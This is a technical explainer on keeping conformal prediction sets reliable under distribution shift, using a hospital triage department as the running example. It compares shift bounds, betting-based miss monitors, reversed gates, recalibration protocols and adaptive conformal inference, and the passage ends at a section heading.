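The department can make a claim about the next patient by assuming that the shift is limited. The usual measure of shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

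A miss is an event, so if d is the distance between the old and the new patients, the miss rate of any given threshold can be at most d higher among the new ones. Averaged over all calibration sets, the miss rate among the new patients is therefore at most 10% + d, or 15% if d is 0.05. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the bound in this way.

This simple version requires all the calibration patients to come from one distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop that condition and allow any drift or dependence. Let Z be the sequence of the n calibration cases and the new one, and let Z^i be the same sequence after the new case and calibration case i trade places. Then

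loss of coverage ≤ [d(Z, Z^1) + … + d(Z, Z^n)] / (n + 1).

Under exchangeability, the swaps don't change the distribution of the scores, so all the distances are zero and the usual guarantee holds. The proof, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also give, compares the new case with each calibration case in turn. A swap can change the probability of any event about the scores by at most the distance between the original and swapped sequences, so the new case can be more likely than the others to have an extreme score only to the extent that the swaps are detectable.

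The general bound can be looser. For independent cases, Barber and colleagues show that each distance in the sum is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the two cases that trade places. With d = 0.05 throughout and 99 calibration patients, the general bound allows a loss of 9.7 percentage points instead of 5. But it handles gradual drift well. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 from one patient to the next, coverage for the patient who arrives right after calibration falls by at most one percentage point.

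Under a drift assumption, a fixed calibration is usable for only a limited time. If the new patients' distance from the calibration population grows by at most 0.004 a day, we can calculate, without using the shift test's result, that the miss rate is at most 12% after five days and 20% after 25.

Distances between whole patient records can be needlessly large. Barber and colleagues prove a tighter bound that uses only the scores, because a change that doesn't affect the scores can't affect coverage. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the means moved to (20, 10), the distance between the old and new data is almost 1, but the distance between their scores is 0.

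A bound based on total variation can be too cautious, because coverage depends only on whether a score exceeds a threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, at any one threshold, between two distributions' shares of scores at or below it. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses this distance in place of total variation and notes that it is often much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound on coverage loss approaches 2, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov version still yields an interval with 90% coverage in the limit.

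### Why silence can't supply the distance

All these bounds require a value for the total variation distance, but an alarm from a shift test can provide only a lower bound on it. For example, if the data establish that a threshold misses 10% of the old patients and at least 15% of the new ones, the distance is at least 0.05. A test that stays silent doesn't provide an upper bound, because the two populations may differ on an event that the test never examined.

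More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem of estimating the total variation distance. Suppose the old distribution is a bell curve, and the new one picks values at random from a fixed list of a trillion draws from that curve. A thousand draws from the list look just like a thousand draws from the curve. Yet the total variation distance is 1, because a value from the new distribution is always on the list and a value from the curve practically never is. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the distance without knowing the densities.

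The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between scores is easier to bound, because labelled scores give an upper limit if the new patients all come from one distribution. The 95% band around the department's 99 calibration scores extends 0.14 to either side, and the band around 1,000 new scores adds another 0.04. Even if the two samples agreed perfectly, the distance could therefore be as high as 0.18 and the miss rate as high as 28%. Counting misses among the same 1,000 patients gave a tighter bound of 14.4% on the average miss rate so far.

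### If only the patient mix has changed

Another kind of assumption restricts the form of the shift but not its size. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Suppose half of the calibration patients and 80% of the new patients are over 65, and the prediction sets miss the correct answer for 16% of patients over 65 and 4% of younger ones. The miss rate then rises from 10% to 13.6%. To bring it back to 10%, the department can weight each calibration patient over 65 by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each younger one by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and set the threshold from the weighted scores. The next patient's set then has 90% coverage again, provided the weights are right and nothing has changed within each age group.

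*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a test martingale on such weights. The martingale adapts to mild changes in the inputs and is meant to raise an alarm only when something else has changed, or when the inputs have moved too far for weights to help. This widens the null hypothesis from no change at all to any change that the weights can handle. In the paper's example, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A somewhat younger patient population should not raise an alarm, but a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children should.

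There is good reason to doubt that a real shift takes only one form. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, gives a medical example. An epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations or partly effective vaccines can change its symptoms. The combined change fits neither covariate shift nor its mirror image, label shift, in which the frequencies of diseases change but their symptoms do not.

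*VX-One* (Santillana, 2026), a small network security preprint, tested attack detectors on traffic from later days. The gap between the detectors' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.40. The later traffic included a family of attacks absent from the training data, so the assumption behind label-shift corrections failed on the day the detectors needed correcting.

### A gate that starts shut

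In all the designs so far, the gate starts open and evidence shuts it. The department can instead keep the gate shut until the data reject the hypothesis that the miss rate is at least b, where b is the highest rate it would accept.

The bets reverse too. For b = 0.20 and an expected miss rate of 10%, the bettor multiplies the wealth by 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 after a miss and by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 after a covered case. If the true miss rate is 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1. If it is higher, the bettor loses on average. If the gate opens when the wealth reaches 20, the probability that it opens wrongly is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

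Reversing the gate matters most when the test is weak because there are few labels. An ordinary gate then stays open for lack of evidence that the calibration has failed, while a reversed gate stays shut for lack of evidence that the calibration still holds. The reversal limits how often the department accepts a bad calibration, instead of how often it rejects a good one.

The waiting time follows from the same arithmetic as the detection delay. If the true rate is 10%, the log-wealth grows by 0.0367 per label for b = 0.20, so it takes about 82 labels to gain the required 3.0. The second column below gives this figure for three values of b:

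| Upper limit b | Labels needed if the miss rate is constant | Days at 40 a day | Labels needed for the running average | Days at 40 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 82 | 2 | 210 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 275 | 7 | 780 | 19 |
| 0.12 | 1,500 | 38 | 5,600 | 140 |

The two counts differ because they support different conclusions. The bettor's game is unfavourable only if every patient's miss rate is at least b. Wealth of 20 is enough to reject that hypothesis, but the rate may have been below b only for a while. Suppose the sets miss none of the first 26 patients and then, after a shift, miss every patient. The wealth for b = 0.20 reaches 20 at patient 26, so the gate opens just before the sets start failing. If the rate is constant, however, the rejection applies to the next patient as well as to the past ones.

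A department that doesn't want to assume a constant rate can open the gate when Fang's upper bound on the running average falls below b. This takes nearly three times as many labels for b = 0.15 and nearly four times as many for b = 0.12 (last two columns). Because the bound holds at all times at once, the gate can shut and reopen as the bound moves without raising the chance of error above the original 5%.

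An unlucky calibration can also keep the gate shut. With 99 calibration patients, the threshold's miss rate exceeds 12% in nearly a quarter of departments even if nothing has changed, so with a limit of b = 0.12 the gate should stay shut in those departments. A department that wants a limit this strict needs a larger calibration set or a more cautious threshold.

The reversed gate is only as reliable as its labels. In the earlier example of missing labels, a true miss rate of 20% looked like 10%. An ordinary gate would stay open for lack of evidence of a shift, and a reversed gate would also open, based on seemingly strong evidence that the rate was below 15%.

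A gate based on the running average can also be slow to shut. After 10,000 labels with a 10% miss rate, the upper bound on the running average is 11.5%. If the miss rate then doubled, it would take about 6,000 more labels, or 150 days, for the bound to rise back above 15%. A department that uses such a gate therefore still needs an alarm that reacts to recent misses.

### Risk monitors as ordinary and reversed gates

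The risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas is an ordinary gate with a tolerance. It computes an upper confidence bound on the risk under the original conditions and a lower confidence bound on the risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error rates.

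They tried this on prediction sets for photographs with artificial fog added, using a target miss rate of 10% and counting a coverage drop of more than five percentage points as harmful. Only the heaviest of the three fog levels was consistently harmful. For the lighter levels, a silent monitor shows at most that the data hadn't established a drop that large.

The monitor also works with a fixed limit in place of the original risk, which makes it easy to compare with its reversal. Suppose the limit is 15% and the department has 1,000 labels. A two-sided version of Fang's interval extends 4.8 percentage points in each direction, so the alarm sounds if more than 19.8% of the labelled cases are misses, and the reversed gate opens if fewer than 10.2% are. Between those rates, the same evidence leaves an ordinary gate open and a reversed gate shut.

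If the risk may drift, the choice of bound matters as much as it did for the reversed gate. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the tightest bounds, which are based on betting, require all cases to share one miss rate. For a drifting rate, they use a bound that remains valid for the running average. The betting bound was tighter only for small samples in their simulations, so the safer choice loses little tightness on a long record.

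More recent monitors try to need fewer true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a second model to label the cases that have no true label. The method computes the average loss with these artificial labels, estimates the error they introduce from the cases with true labels, and subtracts it. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, so the false-alarm guarantee requires no assumption about that model. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy.

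So far, adding unlabelled data has shortened the delay before an alarm only modestly. In an image experiment with one true label and 15 unlabelled pictures per step, the risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The alarm came about 160 steps later, compared with 200 steps for a monitor that used only the true labels. In an experiment with a question-answering language model, the delays were about 220 and 250 steps, respectively. Both experiments used a false-alarm budget of 25%, much looser than the department's 5%.

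A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the image experiment. According to the same paper, such monitors also need hard-to-check assumptions about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Santillana's detectors would not have met these assumptions.

Another successor, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), detects a rise in the loss at an unknown time, with a shorter expected delay for larger rises. Prinster and colleagues argue that monitors that track risk directly tend to detect harmful shifts more slowly than conformal martingales. This is a fair point about alarms, since a martingale can use the whole score and a risk monitor only the loss. But a reversed gate has to bound the miss rate itself, and evidence that the scores still resemble the calibration scores doesn't provide that bound.

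### The claims side by side

The table applies each claim to the triage department, with a target miss rate of 10%, an alarm when wealth reaches 20 and an error level of 5%. Every claim about the next patient needs an assumption about that patient, except the one in the last row, which offers no guarantee.

| Assumption | What the department can claim | Next case or average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed, the sets and the test share a growing reference, and the gate uses only past p-values | Given silence, the next set misses with probability exactly 10% (without the rounding of a fixed threshold) | Next case |
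| Nothing has changed, and the gate has shut with probability at most 5% | Given an open gate, the next set misses with probability at most 10.5% | Next case |
| The labels are correct | Silence of the monitor with factors 2 and 0.889 means fewer than 3.7 + 0.145t misses in t labelled cases | Count of past misses |
| The labels are correct; any shift may occur | With probability 95%, the average true miss rate never exceeds the observed rate plus the margin, for example 14.4% after 100 misses in 1,000 cases | Running average |
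| The miss rate is constant and stays so | Once the reversed bet reaches 20, the miss rate is below b; if it is not, the bet reaches 20 with probability at most 5% | Next case |
| The new scores are within Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance d of the old ones | Without conditioning on silence, the next set misses with probability at most 10% + d | Next case |
| Only the mix of inputs has changed, and the weights are known | With a weighted threshold, and without conditioning on silence, the next set misses with probability at most 10% | Next case |
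| None | No limit below 100%, unless the set contains every possible diagnosis | Next case |

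## How should an alarm lead to a new calibration?

After an alarm, the department can no longer rely on any claim that assumes nothing has changed. It needs a new threshold and perhaps a new model. Vovk and colleagues proposed a simple rule in 2021. They split the training data into three parts, and each part in turn serves as the calibration set for a model trained on the other two. This gives three martingales, and the operator retrains as soon as one of them reaches 100. If there is no shift, each martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, by Ville's inequality, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 3%.

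In a more developed version, the operator sets a retraining date in advance, for example after a million cases, and retrains earlier only if two of the three martingales reach 100 or two of the three CUSUM statistics reach 400,000. Without a shift, the expected number of martingales that ever reach 100 is at most 0.03. A false alarm under the martingale condition requires two of them to reach 100, so its probability is at most 0.03/2, or 1.5%. The CUSUM condition, whose threshold Vovk and colleagues found by simulation, adds another 1.5%, so the total is again 3%.

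These rules determine when to retrain, but Vovk and colleagues leave the retraining for later work. After an alarm, the department has to withdraw the old prediction sets, find out what changed, decide which past patients can still be used for calibration, collect new labels, recalibrate to get a new threshold and restart the monitor.

### Withdrawing the old sets

After the alarm, clinicians should no longer rely on the old prediction sets, so they need a fallback, such as a senior doctor's own list, until the new threshold is ready. If the department keeps using the old sets in the meantime, more extra misses can occur during the wait than before the alarm. For example, if the miss rate doubles, the best miss monitor raises the alarm after about 7 extra misses. Collecting 100 new labels takes another two and a half days, during which the old sets would cause 10 more.

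The model should keep running in the background, because recalibration requires its scores for new patients. Hiding its lists from the clinicians also keeps the lists from influencing the labels.

### Finding out what changed

If the department recalibrates without diagnosing the change, it may adapt its threshold to a fault that it should have repaired. If a scanner is faulty, a new threshold restores coverage by making every list longer, but that threshold will be wrong once somebody fixes the scanner. If new software stores diagnoses under the wrong codes, the model is as good as before, and recalibrating builds the coding error into the threshold.

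The alarm may also be false. In the earlier example, with a 20% prior probability of a shift, a power of 0.9 and a false-alarm budget of 5%, up to 18% of alarms would occur without a shift.

The type of monitor that raised the alarm helps narrow down the cause. In one simulation, Dubey and Huo changed the scores in three ways without changing which cases were covered. A conformal martingale raised an alarm after the change in 14%, 96% and 97% of the streams, respectively, while their miss monitor did so in 0.3% each time. After an alarm from an exchangeability test, the department should therefore first check whether the sets miss more often, because the old threshold may still be adequate.

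### How WATCH separates two kinds of change

WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, automates part of the diagnosis by running two conformal martingales side by side. The main one uses the ordinary nonconformity scores, and the other uses only the inputs, scoring each case by its distance from the nearest training example.

When the input martingale passes a set level, WATCH starts to adapt. It trains a classifier to tell new inputs from the original ones and uses the result to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become. Original cases that resemble the new ones get larger weights, and the main martingale switches to weighted conformal p-values:

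p = (weight of larger scores + θ × weight of equal scores) / total weight

The current case counts among the equal scores, and θ again breaks ties at random. With equal weights, this is the ordinary p-value.

In the earlier example, the share of patients over 65 rises from half to 80%, so each older calibration patient gets a weight of 1.6 and each younger one 0.4. If only 7 of the 99 calibration patients score higher than a new 70-year-old patient, and all seven are over 65, the ordinary p-value lies between 0.07 and 0.08. The seven patients weigh 11.2 out of a total of about 100, so the weighted p-value lies between 0.11 and 0.13. It is higher because a high score is less surprising in an older population.

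The weighted p-values are uniform if age explains the whole change, but they stay too small if a new disease raises the scores within each age group. The classifier needs only inputs, so WATCH can also start correcting the prediction sets before any new diagnosis is final.

Prinster and colleagues read the two martingales together:

| Main martingale | Input martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
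| Silent | Alarm | The inputs have changed mildly, and the weights handle it |
| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs have moved too far for the weights |
| Alarm | Silent | The relation between inputs and answers has changed |

In the last diagnosis, we conclude that the inputs are unchanged because the input martingale raised no alarm, which can be wrong whenever that martingale has low power. The second diagnosis is ambiguous, because the same two alarms occur when both the inputs and their relation to the answers change.

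The experiments support the main idea. On data from a survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless change in the inputs after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The ordinary martingale raised the alarm even though the ordinary sets covered the truth more often than before. The weighted martingale raised no alarm, and its intervals became narrower while keeping 90% coverage. In a test with brightened photographs, the ordinary martingale raised the alarm at even the lightest level of brightening. The weighted martingale raised no alarm when lightly or moderately brightened images were mixed with unaltered ones, but it did at the strongest level, where only 30% of the images were unaltered.

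For harmful changes in the relation between inputs and answers, they compared WATCH with the risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm over 200 runs, with a false-alarm limit of 1%:

| Data | WATCH | Risk monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

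The weights don't explain this advantage, since an ordinary martingale needed 115, 192 and 170 cases. Much of the advantage disappears under a weaker guarantee. When both methods only had to keep the average wait for a false alarm at 20,000 cases or more, the delays were 102 versus 111 cases, 156 versus 154, and 143 versus 193.

Early versions of the WATCH paper claimed that correctly weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations and added the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. A simple change in the inputs meets this condition. However, to save computing time, WATCH stops adding cases to its reference once it starts to adapt. The independence proof assumes a growing reference, so the 1% limit is not proven for the frozen one. The proof also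 assumes correct weights, which WATCH can only estimate.

### Why the cases behind an alarm are a poor calibration set

The department already has labels for the patients who set off the alarm, but those patients aren't a random sample of the new population on which to recalibrate. Their record ends at the alarm because it contains enough misses to trigger it.

The miss monitor that doubles its wealth after a miss and multiplies it by 0.889 after a covered case shows how strong this selection is. If it starts at 1 and sounds the alarm at case 100, there have been exactly 19 misses, whatever the true miss rate is. Suppose that the old threshold has missed 20% of patients from the first case on, and that the department refits it on everyone up to the alarm:

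| Case at which the alarm sounds | Misses by then | Recorded miss rate | Average true miss rate after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 8 | 28% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 11 | 22% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 19 | 19% | 10.0% |
| 200 | 33 | 16.5% | 11.8% |

An early alarm comes from a run of bad luck on top of the shift, so the refitted threshold is too high and the lists are longer than necessary. A late alarm means the new patients happened to produce few misses, so the refitted threshold is too low. After a false alarm at case 100, when the old threshold still misses 10%, refitting would cut the miss rate to 5% but make the lists longer. Refitting after an alarm can therefore err in either direction, whereas refitting on a window that passed the test always erred towards too many misses.

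### When did the change begin?

Adding earlier patients makes the calibration set larger, but those from before the change pull the threshold back towards its old value. Suppose 1,000 labelled patients come from before the change and 100 from after it, and any threshold near the current one misses new patients at twice the rate of old ones. A threshold set to miss 10% of all 1,100 would miss 18% of the new patients. One set to miss 10% of the latest 200, half of them from before the change, would miss 13% of the new patients. The department therefore needs to know when the change began before it can decide which records to discard.

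The miss monitor can be used to estimate when the change happened. If its factors match the miss rates before and after the change, the most likely date is when its wealth was lowest. But each label provides little evidence. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, a date that is off by 40 labels, a full day, is typically only four to six times less likely than the true one. If it rises to 12%, the two dates are almost equally likely. The estimated date also tends to fall just before a cluster of misses, so if a calibration set runs from that date to the alarm, both its start and its end depend on the misses.

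Vovk and colleagues suggest running a martingale backwards from the latest cases until it detects a loss of exchangeability, then retraining on the cases it has covered. This test also detects the change late, so if it needs 67 old patients to detect it, those 67 end up in the new calibration set. With 100 new patients in the example above, the miss rate would then be 12.5%.

It is safer to discard every label up to the alarm and calibrate only on patients who arrive afterwards. The alarm depends only on earlier cases, so it doesn't select among later ones, provided that the change is complete. The department should select patients by arrival date, because a diagnosis that becomes final after the alarm may belong to a patient who arrived before the change. An estimate of when the change began can still help identify patients who have already received unreliable lists. If only the mix of inputs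 has changed, the department can keep using old records with suitable weights.

### Fresh labels from the wrong population

New labels help only if they come from the patients whom the new prediction sets will serve. Dubey and Huo tested a question-answering system that was calibrated on biology and history questions but then received philosophy questions. When evidence of excess misses built up, the system switched to a different language model, with a threshold set on 100 previously unused questions, also from biology and history. After the switch, the miss rate averaged 21% in one version of the experiment and 22% in another, and it exceeded the certified 17.5% in all 400 runs.

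If the department recalibrates on archived patients it had kept in reserve, it makes the same mistake. It needs a random sample of current patients, and it has to wait for their final diagnoses. If each diagnosis takes 14 days, collecting 100 labels takes more than two weeks.

### A certificate for each new threshold

With 100 new labels, the department can compute a new threshold as before, and that threshold will miss 9.9% of patients on average over all possible samples. But the 100 patients drawn may give a much worse threshold, and the restarted monitor would then raise alarms even if nothing further has changed. Dubey and Huo therefore give each new threshold a certificate, which is a high-probability upper bound on its miss rate. They call the value of this bound the allowance, and the monitor checks whether the miss rate exceeds the allowance instead of the 10% target.

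With n = 100 and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, and its calibration-conditional miss rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 91. If the certificate may be wrong with probability 1.25%, the allowance is 0.175, the value that the miss rate exceeds with that probability. An error probability of 5% would give 0.152.

A high allowance makes the monitor slow to detect a rise in the miss rate. Suppose the alarm sounds at a wealth of 40 and the true miss rate rises to 20%. If the allowance is 17.5%, even a bettor who knows the new rate needs about 1,770 labels, or 44 days, to trigger the alarm. With 1,000 calibration patients, the allowance falls to 12.2% and the bettor needs about 150 labels. Labeling 1,000 patients takes 25 days, but a department that expects to keep its new threshold for months would benefit from collecting them, perhaps after starting with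 100.

### The certified-refresh protocol

Certificates become a problem when a system changes often. If a service replaces its model 100 times and each certificate has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Dubey and Huo's protocol keeps the total error within a fixed budget for any number of changes. Here a configuration means everything that determines the scores and the threshold, such as the model and the documents it retrieves. The protocol has four rules:

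1. **Choose the configuration, then draw fresh calibration cases for it.** When Dubey and Huo simulated picking the lowest threshold among 100 candidates and reusing the same cases to calibrate the winner, the miss rate was 15.9%. With new cases for the winner it was 9.9%.
2. **Charge every attempt to one calibration budget, δ_cal.** This includes certificates that the operator computes and then discards. Otherwise an operator could redraw the calibration cases until a conveniently low threshold came up.
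3. **Fix the threshold, the allowance and the bet before each case arrives.** In a simulation where the allowance depended on the outcome of the same case, the false-alarm rate was 15%, against a budget of 5%. Six schedules that obeyed the rule stayed below 3%.
4. **Never reset the wealth when the configuration changes.** An unpaid reset gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm.

A miss multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(1 − b), and a covered case multiplies it by 1 − λb, where b is the allowance and λ is the size of the bet. With b = 0.175 and λ = 1, the factors are 1.825 and 0.825, which average 1 at a miss rate of 17.5%. If the next configuration has an allowance of 15%, the factors become 1.85 and 0.85, and they multiply the existing wealth.

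Let δ_e be the part of the budget reserved for the monitor's own false alarms. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/δ_e. Dubey and Huo prove that if every configuration with a correct certificate stays within its allowance,

P(the alarm ever sounds) ≤ δ_e + δ_cal.

A false alarm can happen in two ways. First, the alarm can sound by chance even though all certificates are correct. In that case no bet is favourable, whichever configuration is in use, because the operator fixed the terms of each bet before seeing the case. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of an alarm to δ_e. Second, some certificate can be wrong. The probability of this is at most δ_cal, the sum of the error probabilities of all attempts, even if the attempts depend on one another. The operator may therefore change the system at any time, for any reason and as often as necessary. If a total budget of 5% is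 split evenly between δ_e and δ_cal, the alarm threshold is 40 instead of 20.

The calibration budget can be divided equally if the operator knows the largest number of attempts. Otherwise, attempt r can receive the share 6/(π²r²), which is 61% for the first attempt and 15% for the second, and the shares never add up to more than 100%. Frequent changes still require a larger allowance or more labels. If δ_cal = 2.5% is divided equally among 100 attempts, each certificate can have only a 0.025% chance of being wrong. The allowance is then 22.9% with 100 labels, and bringing it back to 17.5% takes about 260 labels per attempt.

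In a simulation of 100 successive refreshes without drift, allowing the full 5% error probability for each refresh led to a wrong certificate or an alarm in 99.2% of runs. Dividing the 5% equally among the refreshes reduced this to 4.9%. Almost all of the failures were wrong certificates, since the monitor raised alarms in at most 2.6% of runs. In practice, nobody would notice these failures, because the monitor would stay silent while the thresholds missed more often than certified.

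The theorem limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about what happens after a true one. Each certificate holds only while new cases follow the distribution of its calibration cases, and Dubey and Huo say they don't prove that a refresh after an alarm restores coverage.

### Replaying a language model and swapping it

Dubey and Huo tested the monitor on stored scores from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small language model whose miss rates varied so much by subject. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Each simulated stream began with a mixture of subjects and switched to a single subject after 500 questions. A separate audit had shown, for each subject and calibration set, whether the new miss rate exceeded the allowance.

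All 210 runs with a harmful switch raised an alarm within 5,000 questions, 86% of them within 1,500. None of the 222 others did, of which 192 had a harmless switch and 30 had none. (The figures leave out 18 runs that the audit could not classify, and none of those raised an alarm either.)

The clean separation depends partly on what counts as harmful. The allowances ranged from 7.5% to 19.9%, so under the loosest one, a miss rate of 19%, nearly twice the target, would have counted as harmless. The prediction sets were also of little practical use, because before the switch they contained an average of 8.6 of the ten possible answers. The model never changed, so these runs tested only the monitor.

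In a second experiment, Dubey and Huo did replace the model, switching from Qwen2.5-1.5B to the weaker 0.5B version halfway through streams of 4,000 questions. The questions' subjects stayed the same. When they calibrated the new model on its own scores for 100 fresh questions, the average miss rate was 0.089 both before and after the switch. When they instead computed the threshold from the old model's scores on the same 100 questions, the average miss rate rose from 0.089 to 0.154.

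The weaker model gives correct answers higher nonconformity scores than the stronger model does, so it needs a threshold of about 5.58 instead of 4.92. When the stronger model replaced the weaker one, the inherited threshold was too loose, and the miss rate fell to 5.4%, compared with 7.5% after proper calibration. The published results don't include the spread between runs, so there is no confidence interval for these differences.

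The monitor raised no alarm in any of the 200 runs in which the miss rate rose to 0.154, because that rate is below the allowance of 0.175. Only the rule about fresh calibration prevents such a rise.

### Resetting the wealth or carrying it forward

A department that recalibrates without restarting its monitor will not notice if the new threshold fails. When it restarts the monitor, it has to decide what to do with the wealth accumulated before the restart.

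Restarting the monitor at 1 erases any losses from quiet periods, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent monitors, each limited to a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one can reach 40%. The limit in the retraining rule of Vovk and colleagues also applies to each trained model separately, so a 3% limit per model could allow a 26% chance of at least one false alarm over ten successive models.

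Carrying the wealth forward is enough to keep the lifetime limit, but its effect on power depends on what happened before. In the philosophy experiment, the system changed its model when the wealth reached a tenth of the alarm level, or at the halfway point if that came first. After an early change, the wealth had to grow only another tenfold to reach the alarm level, and the monitor raised the alarm in 92.5% of runs in one version and 95.5% in the other. Resetting the wealth would have discarded the evidence that exposed the failed recalibration.

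After a long quiet period, a new model can inherit almost no wealth from the test. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Simple Jumper for a million cases without a shift, and the median final wealth was 10^−1720. A new model that inherited this wealth would be practically unmonitored. An adaptive bettor loses much less because it stakes little while misses are rare. In Dubey and Huo's runs without drift, it bet on only about one case in a thousand.

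Carrying wealth forward after an alarm makes little sense, because the wealth is already at the alarm level. Under its usual rule, the gate stays shut however good the new threshold is. If the department opens it anyway, the test can't signal a second failure, because the wealth has no further alarm level to reach.

Dubey and Huo's protocol allows resets if the operator divides δ_e among the successive monitors in advance. Each monitor starts at 1 and has its own alarm level. If δ_e is 2.5%, the department could give half of it to the first monitor, a quarter to the second, and so on. The alarm levels would then be 80, 160, 320 and so on, and the lifetime limit would hold for any number of restarts. Each restart makes the next alarm slightly slower. With 1,000 calibration patients and a fixed allowance of 12.2%, each reset would add about 29 labels to the number needed to detect a miss rate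 of 20%, which is less than a day's work for the clinicians.

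## Is it better to recalibrate on an alarm or all the time?

The department needs certificates, divided budgets and fresh calibration sets because it has to justify a new threshold after withdrawing the old one. It could instead adjust the threshold slightly after every label. No calibration would then stay in use long enough to go badly out of date, so there would be nothing for a gate to withdraw. The best-known method of this kind is adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021.

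### Adjusting after every label

The method keeps the calibration scores but changes the miss rate it uses to compute the threshold. Call this working rate α(t) for case t, and let it start at the target α. After each case,

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set omitted the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a fixed step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a covered case raises it by 0.001. The triage department starts with the 90th smallest of its 99 scores as the threshold. After one miss it would use the 91st, and after ten covered cases in a row the 89th.

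Fang adds up the updates to show what drives the method. If S of the first t cases were misses, then

α(t+1) = α + γ(αt − S),

so the working rate depends only on how far the number of misses is from its target. Once the working rate is zero or lower, the method returns every possible diagnosis. Such a set can't miss, so the next update raises the rate again, and it never falls below −γ. Putting −γ on the left and solving for S gives a limit on the realised average miss rate:

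S/t ≤ α + (α + γ)/(γt).

For γ = 0.01 the last term is 11/t, so the department can have at most 21 misses among its first 100 patients (21%) and at most 111 among its first 1,000 (11.1%). These limits hold with certainty for any sequence of patients, however often the population changes, as long as each label arrives before the department issues the next set.

The same sum shows how few extra misses the method needs to adjust to a lasting shift. Suppose any threshold near the current one now misses twice as often as before. The working rate has to fall from 0.10 to 0.05, which takes 0.05/0.01 = 5 misses more than the target allows. The excess miss rate halves after about 35 labels. The best miss monitor raises its alarm only after about 7 extra misses, and the department must then still collect a new calibration set.

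### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the average miss rate over a finished record, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next patient. Suppose a run of simple cases produces no misses among 200 patients. The working rate rises to 0.30, and the threshold drops to the 70th smallest score. If the usual patients then return, their sets miss 30% of the time at first, and it takes about 20 extra misses to bring the working rate back to 0.10. The average miss rate since the start of the record stays below its limit the whole time.

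Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, distinguishes two needs. An auditor reviewing a finished quarter wants 10% of its intervals to have missed, while someone acting on the next interval wants that interval to have 90% coverage. A threshold that is too high for half the quarter and too low for the other half can satisfy the auditor even though no interval has 90% coverage.

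In an extreme case, the sets can meet the target and still be useless. Suppose that after a shift, the true diagnosis of every new patient scores higher than all 99 calibration scores. Eleven misses in a row lower the working rate to 0.001. With 99 scores, any rate below 0.01 produces a list of every possible diagnosis, so the next nine patients get full lists. This raises the working rate back to 0.01, the tenth patient gets a shorter list that omits the true diagnosis, and the cycle repeats. The miss rate over each cycle is exactly 10%, but every list that excludes anything omits the true diagnosis. Adding the new patients' scores to the calibration set would end the cycle, so a department that adapts continuously should also do this.

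The method also makes individual sets less reliable when nothing changes, because chance misses keep moving the working rate. With a large calibration set and a step size of γ = 0.01, the miss rate of the next set varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Raising γ to 0.05 makes the method adapt faster and lowers the limit on extra misses from 11 to 3, but it increases the standard deviation to nearly 5 points.

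The bound applies to the average of observed misses, so a bound on the true miss rate needs a margin for chance. With the margin from Fang's confidence sequence, the average true miss rate over the first 1,000 cases is at most 15.5%, with 95% probability.

### Late labels

Slow diagnoses make continuous adjustment much worse. Suppose the working rate is 0.10 when the miss rate doubles. With the 14-day delay from the earlier example, the first labels from the new population arrive after 560 patients. The working rate then falls by about 0.001 per label and reaches the right value, 0.05, after 50 labels. But the next 510 labels belong to patients who received their lists before the correction, so they keep pushing the rate down, to about −0.46.

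The department would give full lists to roughly 1,000 patients over almost four weeks. Two weeks of late labels from those lists, with no misses among them, would then push the working rate above 0.5, and more than half of the next lists would omit the true diagnosis. At this delay, γ has to be below about 0.003 to keep such swings from growing, but a γ that small makes the method slow to react to a real change. A miss monitor avoids these swings because a constant delay only postpones its alarm.

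### What the department keeps by having a gate

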